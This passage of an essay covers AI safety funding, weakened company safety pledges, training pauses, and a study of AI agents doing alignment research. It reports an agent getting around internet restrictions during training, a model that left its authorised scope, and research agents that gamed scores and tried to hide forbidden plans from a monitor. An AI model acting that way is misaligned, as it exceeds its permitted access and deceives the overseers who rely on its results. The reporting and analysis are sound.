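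This is far more than Yudkowsky expected in 2013. But Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, many times the Alignment Project's total funding. Berger said government institutes had struggled to keep staff and that Redwood, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, clearly would not exist without philanthropy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index report* concludes that governance and evaluation methods are struggling to keep pace with AI. Muehlhauser, who now makes AI grants at Coefficient, was right to worry about whether the measures would be enough.

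### Promises under competition

The companies largely determine whether the measures are enough, and they have a mixed record of keeping their promises. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the alignment of superhuman AI within four years. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. In May 2024 both leaders left and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests.

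The pledge was also smaller than it sounded. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, spread over four years, while AI companies were expanding very quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold each year. If a company's computing power grew at that rate, a fifth of its original stock would be 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two. So even if a company keeps a promise of a fixed amount, safety researchers get a smaller share of its computing power as it grows.

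Anthropic weakened a different promise, its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The theory of bad equilibria predicts this change.

Later in 2026, however, companies did pause some training. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training,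 and OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

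These pauses set the companies back in a race, so competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. But most of them followed failures that the companies had already seen, and those with a known length lasted only weeks. Anthropic's abandoned pledge covered a harder case, in which a company would have to stop because its safeguards might fail, even with a rival close behind. Dario Amodei has since argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for industry-wide coordination, so that companies can slow down together. Until they have such an arrangement, the third step of the argument for hope is the weakest.

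### AI systems that do the research

Muehlhauser's version of the argument also included the hope that early AI systems would help solve the safety problem, and the Superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study from Anthropic, tested how well current AI could do such research on ten known faults, including flattery, deception and obeying harmful requests.

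For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and used the method to train a small language model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents could see one another's results before trying again. They were not allowed to train on test questions or answers from a more capable model.

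The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model started at 60% and training raised it to 80%, the method had closed half the gap. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. With two tests, a method that closed 80% of the gap on one and 20% on the other scored 40%. A method that made no improvement on even one test scored zero overall, which kept the agents from neglecting the harder tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

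For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the group submitted ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution that this was not a direct comparison, since the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky results. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was.

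In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the two models may differ more in behaviour that the audit didn't cover.

The agents also sometimes cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result, though the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

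The most important limit is that each of these faults already had a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment also involves many tasks that nobody can grade reliably. Automated research on those tasks could convince both people and AI agents despite containing a critical error, and developers would then trust an unsafe system. Wei Dai raised the same worry about MIRI's small team in 2013. AI that can produce thousands of plausible proposals makes it more pressing, because people have less time to check each one.

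### Ideas or computing power?

The study suggests that for faults with good tests, a team's size and original ideas matter much less than they used to. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training. A small group can afford this, and Chen and colleagues published their code. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results over 30 runs.

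When proposals are this easy to produce, the main expense is testing them. One graphics processor can try 48 methods a day if each takes half an hour. But some faults may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days. A test that needed 100 processors for two days would use 4,800 processor-hours, 9,600 times as much as a half-hour run. Only a large company, a government or a very well-funded nonprofit could run many of those. Coefficient now encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets, but money isn't enough for research like the trial on the early version of Claude, which needed an unreleased model that outsiders can study only with the company's permission.

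For such work, computing power and access to models probably matter more now than the number of researchers or the quality of their first ideas. Insight still matters in deciding what to test. When the agents optimised for a single test, their methods did not generalise well, so their success depended on people choosing several different tests. Insight matters even more for faults that nobody yet knows how to measure, because the agents have nothing to optimise until somebody works out what a good result would look like.
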